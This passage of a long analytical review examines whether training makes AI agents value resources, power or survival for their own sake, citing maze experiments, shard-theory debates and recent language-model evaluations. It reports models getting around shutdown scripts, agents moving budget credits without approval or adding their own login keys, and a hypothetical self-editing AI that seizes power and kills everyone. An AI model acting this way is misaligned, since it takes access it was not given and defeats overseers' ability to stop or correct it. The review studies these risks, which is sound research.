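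The agent may have learned to pursue keys because collecting them gave it more frequent feedback than opening chests, and the two were correlated throughout training. It had also never encountered surplus keys in training, so it had no reason to learn when to stop collecting them. Its behaviour is consistent with either a desire for keys as such or a simple habit of heading for any key in sight. To distinguish between these, a researcher would need an agent that could understand that a key was useless, and this one may not have understood what keys were for.

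In this game, the agent favored keys over chests when the two conflicted. Breadth of reinforcement can't explain this, since keys had been useful in only one kind of task. So a means can displace the end it served without being useful everywhere. The result doesn't settle whether a drive reinforced in a thousand tasks would override values that were each reinforced in only one.

### The corner, the cheese and the wall

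Koch and colleagues also trained the maze agent described earlier, which kept heading for the corner where it had always found cheese. Kokotajlo describes the agent as having learned to go to the top-right region and, once there, to go to the cheese. On this reading, the agent still valued cheese, but only in one part of the maze.

As Kokotajlo notes, a rule of getting the cheese in the top-right corner and avoiding it anywhere else would have fitted the training equally well. The agent presumably learned the rule it did because networks of that design pick up some ideas more easily than others, and researchers are not yet good at predicting which. In another of Koch and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow gem nearly always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

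The corner is a poorer example of a means than a key, because a key opens a chest, while the corner was only where the cheese happened to be. The maze agent therefore shows that training can lead an agent to pursue something that merely accompanies reward. This is relevant to convergent drives, because resources often accompany success too, but it does not show an agent pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful.

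An agent's movements can also be a poor guide to what it values. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues examined the agent that played CoinRun, the game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. One part of the agent's network chose its moves, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin's presence did not noticeably change them.

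The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. If it had been acting on the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead it kept moving right in all 114 cases. Its behaviour suggests that it had only learned to go right, even though its critic assigned value to the wall. The agent that collected useless keys may likewise have collected them out of habit, without predicting any reward from them.

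### Teaching an agent when to stop

Later work has examined how easily training can prevent the behaviour seen in these early demonstrations in simple games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but some had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could learn that extra keys were useless. They varied the share of 10-key mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

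With ordinary training, agents kept giving keys too much priority until about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. The threshold was about the same in a game where the cheese was usually in a corner, but only about 1% in a game where it was usually on a dish.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents collected too many keys even though they could see the whole maze. When the original experiment was proposed, one reader expected over-collecting mainly from agents that could see only a small area around them, because an agent that saw the whole maze could more easily learn to take the nearest key to the nearest chest.

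They attribute the failures to the small effect that rare mistakes have on average reward. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze, and 1% of the mazes have surplus keys. An agent that earned nothing in those mazes would lose at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the best possible behaviour, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average reward, the agent may still hoard keys.

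Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training agents more often in the mazes where they fell furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that wastes time on useless keys falls well short in mazes full of them, so this method should give it more of those mazes. When the researchers calculated the best possible scores exactly, the most advanced version of the method worked whenever the original mixture contained any such mazes, even one in 100,000.

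On keys and chests, the same version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results. The agent had seldom scored well where chests were scarce, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do there. A company that judged an agent's use of computing time only against that agent's own record could make the same mistake.

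These results support the argument that training can restrain hoarding, but trainers need enough tasks in which the resource is useless and a score that reflects the waste. In the earlier invented example, stockpiling hurt in 150 of a thousand tasks, above the highest threshold Abdel Sadek and colleagues found. But their thresholds differed tenfold between simple games, so they are a poor guide to how many such tasks an office agent would need.

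### Wants that outlast their reward

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing breadth. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned one goal and then another, with only the second earning reward in the second stage. Brown and Young then gave each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted an agent's choice in about 90% of the rest.

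The agents still valued features of their first goal after it had stopped earning reward. For example, one agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. However, the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so the old preferences never reduced its reward. This result shows that a preference can survive when training stops rewarding it, but not that it would survive if training penalized it.

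When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the new goal's other feature less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the rewarded object is attractive enough.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose an object is attractive enough once its features' values add up to 2, and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond raises both red and diamond to 1. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to the cross shape. Red ends at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. If the agent had trained only on the red cross, it would have valued the cross shape at 1.

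If the agent learned twenty red shapes together, the same arithmetic would give red a value of about 1.9 and each shape about 0.1. The agent would then usually choose a red object of an unfamiliar shape over a blue cross. This is the argument from breadth on a small scale, since a feature shared by many goals overrides a feature that belongs to one. But red's value could never exceed 2, because training stops raising it once the agent finds its goals reliably enough.

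Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once, and their agents learned at most two goals. Red was also part of the goal rather than a way of reaching it. A convergent drive has to be learned from things that take time and only sometimes help, so its value may grow more slowly than red's.

An agent can be drawn to useless tools even in a task it wasn't trained on. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a language model prompted, but not trained, to cross a grid picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

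An AI system could also mistake a person's means for an end. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may care about her health and not about vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of learning what people want from their choices fail to distinguish means from ends, and gives a simple example in which the resulting agent does things its user would strongly object to. The mistake would be in the goal developers give the agent, so it could happen even if the agent never developed drives of its own.

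### Money, the sea and a job well done

Shard theorists take people as their main example of how reward creates values. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described something close to a convergent drive in people's desire for money. Money is originally worth only what it will buy, he wrote, but "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it", and that desire can keep growing as a person loses interest in the things money buys.

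Mill thought the same happened with power and fame, and gave an early version of the argument from breadth. Power and fame help people get nearly everything else they want, so people come to associate them with all their other desires, which makes the desire for them intense. But Mill was using these examples to argue that people can come to love virtue for its own sake in the same way. If he was right, an agent that is honest at first only because honesty earns reward could come to value honesty for itself.

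The American psychologist Gordon Allport extended the idea to adult motives in general in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), arguing that a motive can become independent of the needs that first produced it. A man who went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after he retires with plenty of money. A craftsman may feel compelled to do careful work even when careless work would pay just as well.

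These cases suggest that a means can become an end, but not that widely useful means are more likely to do so than others. Sailing, for example, is useful in very few situations. If a sailor's love of the sea can outlast his need for wages, an agent's care with customer records might outlast the reward that produced it. Such motives may not be independent, though, since the retired sailor may miss the company, the freedom or the chance to use his skills.

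The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that something paired with many kinds of reward becomes rewarding in more situations. Food is rewarding mainly to a hungry animal, but money has been paired with food, warmth, entertainment and much else, so it remains rewarding whichever of these a person lacks. Skinner called such things generalized reinforcers and included attention, approval and control over one's surroundings among them. He thought they could eventually remain rewarding without the original rewards, as with a miser who would sooner starve than part with money.

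Skinner's account explains why a desire for money would operate in more situations than a desire for food. It gives less reason to think that the desire for money would outweigh the desire for food when the two conflict. Most hungry people who have money spend it on food, and misers are unusual.

### Earning more chocolate than one can eat

It is hard to tell when someone outside a laboratory has earned too much, because they might always need their savings later. Christopher Hsee and colleagues avoided this problem in *Overearning* (2013). In one experiment, participants spent five minutes listening to pleasant music, which they could interrupt with an unpleasant noise. They earned a chocolate by listening to the noise enough times. They then had another five minutes to eat the chocolates they had earned, and they knew they couldn't take any away.

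Participants earned chocolates by listening to unpleasant noises, and some needed to hear far fewer noises per chocolate than others. Those who needed fewer earned 10.7 chocolates on average but ate only 4.3, so they put up with noise to earn about six chocolates each that were of no use to them.

Hsee and colleagues favoured the explanation of "mindless accumulation", in which people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. Participants did about the same amount of work whether each chocolate took a little work to earn or a lot, so those who could earn them quickly ended up with far too many. People accumulated less and were happier when the researchers prompted them to think about what they would do with their earnings.

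These results are good evidence that people keep acquiring things beyond what they can use, but they count against the idea that people wanted the extra chocolates for their own sake. As with useless computing time, a reminder should weaken a habit but not a desire for the thing itself. The participants may have been more like the agent that kept collecting keys than like Mill's lover of money.

### How much people want

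Some studies suggest that even desires for very useful things usually have limits. In *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936), John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to work for tokens they could exchange for food. They learned to prefer these tokens to worthless ones. They evidently wanted the tokens, but their desire depended on what they could exchange the tokens for.

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked nearly 8,000 people how much money they would need for their ideal life. Participants chose among imaginary lotteries with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, although they could have chosen a larger prize without giving anything up.

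Lottery winners' behaviour also suggests that the desire for money weakens somewhat as people get more of it. In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) studied people in Massachusetts who received their prizes in yearly instalments. For each extra dollar of prize money a year, the winners' earnings from work fell by about 11 cents. Evidence from behaviour is useful here because people may be wrong about what would satisfy them, and someone who actually had $10 million might want $20 million.

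Someone who wanted money only for what it buys should work less after winning, as these people did. The effect was small, but this doesn't show that many of them still wanted money for itself. People also work for company, status and interest, so a winner who stays in a job may care little about the pay.

Kokotajlo suggests that people come to value things like reputation, success at work and honesty because these are easy to notice and pursuing them often leads to reward. On this account, usefulness helps explain how a value arises, but people still end up with varied values rather than a single desire for whatever is most useful.

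Most people have limited wants, but this is less reassuring about AI systems. A society can cope with misers because they are rare and nobody can copy them. But a company may run thousands of copies of one trained agent, and if that agent has an unlimited desire for resources, all the copies will too.

### Whether evolution counts as evidence

Natural selection, rather than learning, may have given people some of their desires for useful things. Staying alive, exploring and gaining status helped people's ancestors leave descendants, and people now want these things without thinking about descendants. One commenter argued that this is strong evidence that selection turns means into ends, and that it supports shard theory's basic account of how values form.

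Koch and colleagues make a similar comparison, describing friendship, food and love as things people pursue because these once correlated with reproductive success. A taste for rich food helped when food was scarce, but now often leads to obesity. In the same way, the agent's pursuit of keys worked well only while keys were scarce.

A leading shard theorist denied that evolution is relevant, because shard theory is about what creatures learn during their lives and makes no predictions about how natural selection changes genomes. He also thought that people often try to prove too much with arguments from selection, and that early versions of shard theory had been wrong to focus on selection among circuits in the brain.

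The commenter conceded that no one could have used the argument to predict which values would emerge, only to explain them afterwards. But the commenter replied that genes that made helpful values more likely would still have spread, even if each person learned those values from scratch.

Both of them could be right, because some parts of AI development resemble evolution and others resemble learning. Kokotajlo compares natural selection to a company trying out different models and training methods, and learning within a lifetime to the training of one model. Inborn drives might then be evidence of what would happen if a company repeatedly redesigned its agents' rewards and kept whatever worked best. They would be much weaker evidence about an agent that learns from fixed rewards, which is the main case the argument about convergent drives addresses.

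Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg simulated the first of these processes in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Their simulated animals learned from an internal reward, and the researchers searched through many possible internal rewards for the one that led the animals to eat most often.

In one version, the animals could find food in boxes only during the second half of their lives. The best internal reward the search found also rewarded the act of opening a box, so the animals learned to open boxes while they were still empty. These animals valued a means for its own sake. But the search had put that value into their reward from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that learning alone would have produced it.

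Whether an inborn desire for survival counts as a means turned into an end also depends on which goal is taken as final. The commenter treated survival as a means of passing on genes. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) instead treats surviving long enough to reproduce as an organism's final goal, and regulating temperature, acidity and salt as means to it. Regulating these is useful in almost any environment, but an organism needs to keep each one within a range, not increase it without limit. Selection can therefore produce drives that are widely useful but can still be satisfied.

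*AGI safety from first principles* suggests that evolution gave people a drive toward power itself, which makes it hard to tell how much of their pursuit of power comes from reasoning about its uses. Humans took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead, as many individuals each extended their own influence a little by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further.

Money is a better test than power or status of whether learning can turn a means into an end, because coins and banknotes are too recent for natural selection to have given people a taste for them. Someone who loves money must have acquired that love during their lifetime. But they may love the status or security that money represents, in which case learning has only given an inborn desire a new object.

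## Whether reflection demotes a strong drive or entrenches it

People who love money sometimes notice that they care about it too much, and try to change. An agent that examined its own values might do the same if it found it was gathering more resources than it could use. Or it might conclude that resources were what it had wanted all along, and drop the values that got in the way. Both predictions start from the fact that resources help with almost everything else the agent cares about.

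### The case for demotion

An agent needs resources to pursue its other values, but not an excess of them. In the earlier test for an intrinsic desire, k was the number of points an agent would give up for computing time beyond what the time was worth as a means. If k is 6, the agent will give up as many as 7 points for computing time that is worth 1 point to the rest of its values.

Suppose the agent also values punctuality and fairness to customers. These values give it a reason to spend the 1 point but not the other 6, which it could have spent on faster deliveries or refunds. A reflective agent could therefore set k to zero, removing only the excess drive, and still seek computing time whenever that was likely to serve its other values.

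A commenter on *Value systematization*, an essay about how an agent's values might become simpler and more consistent, gives another reason to expect this. The commenter thinks an agent with several values has no reason to replace them with a single aim that roughly sums them up. The agent may use that aim as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but it will check from time to time that the shortcut still serves the original values. "Get more resources" is one such shortcut, and an agent that kept checking would notice when it stopped working. The commenter thinks an ideal agent would never forget which of its aims were only means, though people do forget.

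The argument considers only how the drive affects everything else the agent values. But if k is greater than zero, the agent also wants resources for their own sake, and setting k to zero is a loss by that standard. The agent will therefore set k to zero only if its other values outweigh the drive when it decides.

### The case for entrenchment

A drive for resources is more likely than most values to be active when an agent reviews its own motives. The review gives the agent a chance to become more capable or harder to switch off, and a convergent drive responds to such chances. Fairness to customers may play no part, because the review doesn't resemble dealing with a customer who has a faulty drill.

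The agent's other values may also support the drive, because the drive helps the agent act on all of them. Suppose the agent could spend its money on a refund fund, which would be fairer to customers, or on a second delivery van, which would make deliveries more punctual. Saving the money lets it put off the choice, so both values can give it a reason to save for now. If it keeps putting off the choice, its savings will keep growing, even though neither value gives it a reason to save for the sake of saving.

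A drive that influences an agent's plans also gives the agent a reason to protect that drive. An agent with a drive to gather resources can predict that it will gather less if it weakens the drive, and because of the drive, it counts that as a reason against the change. The law student turned down her offer for a similar reason. An agent that cares about honesty has the same reason to go on caring about it, so this protection isn't special to convergent drives.

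Rationalization especially favours convergent drives, because it is much easier to argue that savings serve one's other values than that a taste for cruelty does. An agent can defend almost any reserve as something it keeps "just in case", and it will sometimes be right. If it checks only whether the drive has been useful, it will approve the drive, because the drive usually has been. It has to check whether reserving the last processor was worth what it gave up to do so.

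### Which values take part

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner, a co-founder of shard theory, describes how an AI with several values might settle conflicts between them. Turner imagines developers who want an AI to care about diamonds, a simpler test case than human values. They reward it for approaching diamonds, then place a diamond at the end of each chess game, maze or other task. The AI comes to value diamonds, but it also acquires a drive for power, because power-seeking habits help with many of the tasks. It also develops a liking for games and a weak desire for human approval.

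Seeking power remains useful as training continues, so the drive grows relative to the AI's other values. Those values favour plans that would stop this growth, so the AI has an alignment problem of its own. It eventually rewrites itself to remove the conflicts. For example, its desire to look at nearby diamonds might make it miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere, but it could satisfy both desires by acquiring those first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner calls this settlement a values handshake, and it leaves the AI with one stable set of preferences that applies in every situation.

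Only values active at the time take part in the handshake. Turner expects the drive for power to be active in most situations, especially when the AI can gain options or improve its chances of survival. The desire for human approval is active mainly around humans in the setting where training began. Turner's examples of the AI's final preferences include gains in power, diamonds and won games, but not human approval. By then the AI has killed everyone, which Turner allows because the story is only about getting diamonds made.

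In this story the drive remains one of the agent's motivations after reflection, without becoming a mere means or taking over. The desire for diamonds prevails because the developers put a diamond at the end of every task. A concern for people would need similarly broad reinforcement to prevail.

The earlier illustration with twenty contexts shows how much it could matter which values are active during reflection. There, the drive for resources reached a strength of 4.0, and each of twenty narrow values reached 0.2. Suppose the strengths of values that agree add together. If all twenty narrow values are active and oppose the drive, their combined strength is 4.0, equal to the drive's. If only ten are active, their combined strength is 2.0 and the agent follows the drive 88% of the time. With a hundred contexts, the drive and the full set of narrow values would each reach 20. In this model,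 breadth gives the drive no advantage over all the narrow values combined, but a large advantage when many of them are inactive.

An agent could activate more of its values by working through concrete cases. *Shard Theory* compares reflection to testing moral philosophies against one's intuitions to find a rule that fits them all. An agent that tested a proposed rule on a product recall, a refund and a leaked medical record would activate values that the rule alone might not.

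One critic of Turner's plan argues that the result depends heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts between its values. Many human values operate only in a narrow range of situations. Most people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or might decide that people in front of them deserve no more concern than people in the abstract. The critic sees no reason why reflection should lead Turner's AI to settle on diamonds, when many of its other values would concern things like understanding the world.

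The critic also doubts that the strongest value will prevail. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet after reflection only the unease may remain. If so, a weak concern for customers could outlast a strong drive for resources.

Turner replies that an AI which decides mainly by counting diamonds will reject any new set of preferences that would produce none. On the mockery example, Turner thinks strong enjoyment is some evidence that a person will endorse a desire, but agrees that strength in one context isn't enough. To last, a value also has to be active in many contexts and during reflection. Enjoyment of mockery may disappear because it conflicts directly with kindness and empathy. A drive for power conflicts with making diamonds mainly because both use energy, and Turner expects an agent to settle such conflicts by dividing resources.

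This reply gives good reason to think that a value that is already dominant will stay dominant, but the same reasoning would apply to a dominant drive for power. Even a drive for power that isn't dominant would meet Turner's conditions for lasting, since it is active in most situations and seldom conflicts directly with the agent's other values.

### Merging or seizing control

The critic of shard theory who proposed the logit model expects agents to become more coherent and goal-directed over time, but is unsure how this will happen. Some shards may take control from the others, or the shards may merge and reconcile. A concern for customers could keep some influence if the shards merge, but might have none if other shards take control.

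Another researcher pressed Turner to explain how shards resolve conflicts and how they become an agent whose values no longer change when it reflects. The researcher also asked what would correct a shard that contained a distorted version of human values before the agent's values became fixed, and what would stop the agent from spending most of its resources on things that people don't value or from adopting a bad philosophical idea.

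In a related exchange, Turner agreed that many such agents would end up roughly maximizing a single function, but argued that they would choose the function by the standards they already had. For example, an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds may end up with fewer of both if it daydreams about dogs at work, so it has a reason to stop daydreaming. But it would not choose a function that led it to fill half the universe with tiny dog-like squiggles, because it could foresee that result and would dislike it.

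The researcher answered that the shards might make a mistake, or choose a function that suited the AI but not people. Competition might also force AIs to become single-minded before they were ready.

Turner's safeguard works best against outcomes that look absurd in advance. Hoarding may never look absurd, because each addition to a reserve is small and has a plausible use. An agent could approve a rule that gave slightly too much weight to resources and discover only much later that it had left little for anything else.

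Drives could also merge into a drive for power without any conflict between them. *Value systematization* suggests that a simpler, broader value may absorb several narrow ones. For example, curiosity, a wish for better tools and a habit of stockpiling could become a single aim of gaining power over the world.

Shard theory doesn't settle which outcome is more likely. In a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant found the theory a fairly good description of current language models but expected greater intelligence and more reflection to turn such systems into maximizers by default. Another was still unsure whether the theory was meant to apply after the more strategic shards had taken control.

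### How far the agent can edit itself

An agent may decide that it cares too much about resources and still be unable to care less. In a reply under *Shard Theory*, one participant was unsure whether people can get rid of a value just by thinking about it. If an agent can't, it may have to manage its drive with rules, such as a cap on spare processors, and it will keep finding reasons to bend them because it still has the drive.

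More control over its own mind would let the agent demote the drive properly, but would also let it remove other desires. A commenter on Udell's overview objected that an AI might make itself more coherent by "crushing / erasing a subset of its desires", possibly including those about human flourishing. The commenter compared this to people who would gladly erase their appetite for junk food or their selfish streak if they could. Even without access to their brains, people have ordinary tricks for breaking habits, and in moral arguments they sometimes accept a conclusion that one of their own values condemns.

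The commenter also considered a remedy: giving the AI a strong meta-preference, or preference about its own preferences, against erasing its desires in this way. The commenter thought this was a promising subject for research but not yet a reason for optimism.

A shard theorist replied that developers who understood how rewards form an agent's values could also use rewards to influence how those values interact. The commenter agreed that the same learning process probably produces preferences and meta-preferences, but thought meta-preferences would be harder to train. Trainers can guess what an agent is thinking about when it is looking at something, and reward it accordingly, but they would need powerful tools for reading its internal activity to do the same when it is thinking about its own preferences.

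Another reader imagined being able to modify themselves. They would probably improve their ability to achieve a few goals: having a positive impact, perhaps getting a lot of money or power, and becoming extremely good at some skill. They would remove desires such as those for good food and revenge. This worried the reader, because the remaining goals felt more like things to maximize.

Two of the three desires that survived resemble convergent drives, which fits the case for entrenchment. But the reader hesitated over money and power, and might have wanted them mainly as a means to impact. The reader also kept a decent goal and dropped a vicious one. This is one person's guess about what they would do, so it is weak evidence even about people. It does show that someone can see losing most of their desires as a natural result of self-improvement.

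An AI might be able to act on such a choice. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes one that can read and rewrite its own network, study the records of its training and test changes on an isolated copy. It could limit how strongly each value activates, cancel a training update, or return to an earlier version of itself if its values began to drift. These tools would help the AI restrain a growing drive for power. But Turner warns of an "internal coup", in which a few values suddenly lead the AI to modify itself rapidly while they dominate its decisions.

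The speed of editing therefore matters as well as its extent. If changes took effect only after a month of ordinary work, the agent would meet customers, deadlines and private records in the meantime, and the values tied to them could affect its final decision. An agent that could rewrite itself in a second would decide with whatever values were active in that second. It might also be unable to recover from a mistake because, as Turner notes, an AI can reverse a bad change only if it is still motivated to. An agent that has deleted its concern for privacy may see no reason to restore it.

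An agent might delete a value to save effort, even if it has no wish to suppress any of its values. The commenter under *Value systematization* who compared broad aims to shortcuts suggests that agents will remove values that never change their decisions. In the example, a psychopath loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Killing would always mean losing too much money and power, so the psychopath gets rid of the urge. If a value is sometimes strong enough to outweigh the others, the agent could keep a version that activates only in those cases.

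By this rule, the concern for safety that outweighed the drive in only four situations out of a hundred should survive. But the agent would have to think of those four situations while deciding what to delete, because the concern would look useless if it considered only the other ninety-six.

### Whether the agent recognizes the drive as a means

An agent can check whether a drive still serves its purpose only if it knows the drive has one. Turner's website, TurnTrout, describes the motive developers want as seeking power temporarily, to complete an assigned task. If an agent with that motive examined itself, it would find both a purpose for the drive and a natural stopping point. An agent that wanted power for its own sake might find neither, since in Turner's view, as relayed in the comments under *Intrinsic power seeking*, the circuits involved seek power "just 'cuz".

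Training could also hide a drive's original purpose if the reasoning behind it is lost through disuse, as Redwood Research suggested. The agent would then remember that it sought resources but have no reasoning left to examine. Turner suggests that people may be in a similar position. If useful things regularly become values in their own right, that would help explain why people can't easily tell by introspection which of their desires are means and which are ends.

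Even an agent that discovers the drive's origin might keep the drive. A retired sailor can know that he first went to sea for the wages and still long for the sea. The discovery leads the agent to demote the drive only if the agent cares about the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it for the sake of something else.

The same scrutiny could also undermine decent values. An agent that became honest because honesty earned reward might conclude that honesty, too, was only a means. *Value systematization* describes a person who values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. An agent that distrusted every value it learned in training would have little left to judge those values by.

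Behaviour may therefore be more informative than origins. An agent that could run copies of itself could give one of them the earlier test with useless computing time. It would then know the size of its excess desire, even if it couldn't tell how it had acquired it, and could compare the points the copy gave up with what those points could have achieved for its other values.

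## What tests on language models show, and the experiment still missing

Nobody has yet given a language model the full test with useless computing time. But since 2025, researchers have measured how often these models take resources without permission, resist shutdown, or put a good score ahead of their instructions.

These measurements bear on two predictions that Turner made in 2024 alongside the argument about ordinary tasks. The first was that agents would be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and the second was that they would seek power in unfamiliar settings without any larger plan. Turner admitted that the predictions were vague and was not certain of either, but thought they should apply to systems built within three years, by 2027.

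### Steering models toward power

A short instruction can change how much a model talks about seeking power. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, deceive people or escape monitoring. An AI judge found such behaviour in 82% of the answers from one version of the open model Qwen3 when the prompt ended by encouraging the model to protect its ability to act, and in 3% when the prompt ended by demanding openness and obedience.

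This doesn't test Turner's prediction about steering, because Hoscilowicz did not try to steer the models toward anything else. A model that follows instructions closely might move just as far toward saving electricity or collecting stamps. Versions of Qwen3 not trained to follow instructions moved about half as far, which suggests that much of the effect came from that training.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same scenarios to follow a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model gave power-seeking answers 25% of the time after learning from example answers, and 38% of the time after learning which answers people preferred. The rate reached 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 36% before the last two stages of training to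 22% after them.

Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make models more power-seeking. But this training rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where money, access or staying switched on would do little to help a model. The argument from breadth predicts that a drive for such things will grow only where they raise the score.

The measurements are also rough. Two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers when the rate peaked. Alparslan and colleagues also cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to think for longer might have reached the limit before describing a plan.

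The scenarios also make it hard to tell whether a model's response shows what it would really do or only what fits the story. In one, the model manages a small team, a member has fallen ill, and the boss "only cares the results" and may replace the model. The model must then write a progress report. If it hides the delay caused by the illness, it may be protecting itself, or it may be playing the part of a manager who is afraid of being replaced.

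### Agents with real work to do

Two studies from 2026 gave models working computers instead. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux system and checked whether they acquired or protected anything beyond what the job required. For example, an agent setting up remote login would fail if it also added its own key so that it could return later. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of those. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated rates of this behavior between 0% and 5.6%, depending on the model.

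Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but much of its behaviour looked like confusion. It could see the names of later tasks and sometimes began them without being asked, guessing what they required. In some runs, the researchers threatened to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The threat did not raise the overall rate, but Claude Opus 4.6 responded to it by going back to repair earlier work, openly stating that the aim was to get above 70%.

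The benchmark may miss a mild drive for power. Azarm and colleagues adjusted their judges to ignore unnecessary administrator privileges where using them was standard practice, so the judges would tend to overlook a model that takes slightly more than a job needs.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to separating a desire for resources from their usefulness. The study tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the shortcut was to move credits from another team's budget without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86.

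How often agents took the shortcut depended greatly on how useful it was. The table shows the rates when the researchers changed the rules or the official procedure.

| Is the shortcut allowed? | Does it help? | Does the official procedure work? | Runs in which agents took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 1.9% |
| No | Yes | No | 17.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5% |

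The last row resembles the test for an intrinsic desire. The agents had permission to use the shortcut and almost never did when it was useless. This is good evidence that these models had no strong desire for the resources available. It does not show what would happen to an agent whose training had rewarded taking resources in thousands of tasks, because nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows how often their training rewarded this.

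Most agents that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. These findings fit Turner's prediction of power-seeking without a larger plan. But the agents' indifference to useless shortcuts fits the sceptics' view better.

### Refusing to shut down

The highest rates come from experiments on shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the most thorough of them, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

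When the prompt told models to allow the shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said the shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad adds that this was one task, that no serious harm was at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

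Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried a similar task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At first, the model complied in only 7% of runs, going straight ahead with the command that would shut it down. Many of the other runs were fairly innocent, since the researchers also counted it as a failure if the model stopped to save its answers. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when told it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model, and it also complied when the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers.

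So the models seem to have resisted shutdown in order to finish the maths. One reader commented that this is exactly how instrumental convergence works. One of the investigators replied that a model may resist because shutdown would interrupt a particular task, which is different from the possibility that reinforcement learning in general has taught it to preserve itself whenever it can. The investigator thought that the results were fully explained by the task and the instructions, and were no longer evidence of a general drive.

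A convergent drive is a general one. If Gemini had one, a clear instruction overrode it in all 1,000 runs, even under threat of deletion. This is evidence against a dominant drive for self-preservation in this model. The main caveat is that Gemini may not have believed the threat. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the original instructions, it reasoned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The test also set self-preservation against obedience, which training rewards very widely, so it gives little evidence about whether a narrow value could have withstood a drive for self-preservation.

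*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language models in a more openly dangerous setting, where they controlled simulated creatures that gathered energy, reproduced and attacked one another. When researchers told the agents to fetch treasure through lethal poison, compliance fell from 100% to 33%. But the agents may have been imitating the stories and nature books in their training data, which describe how living creatures behave near poison.

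*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested models in 1,000 scenarios that threatened their survival, and linked their misbehaviour to a pattern of internal activity associated with a self-preserving personality. A measure like this could help detect a drive that doesn't show in behaviour, but it would not reveal whether the personality came from reinforcement or from the human writing the model learned to imitate.

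### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

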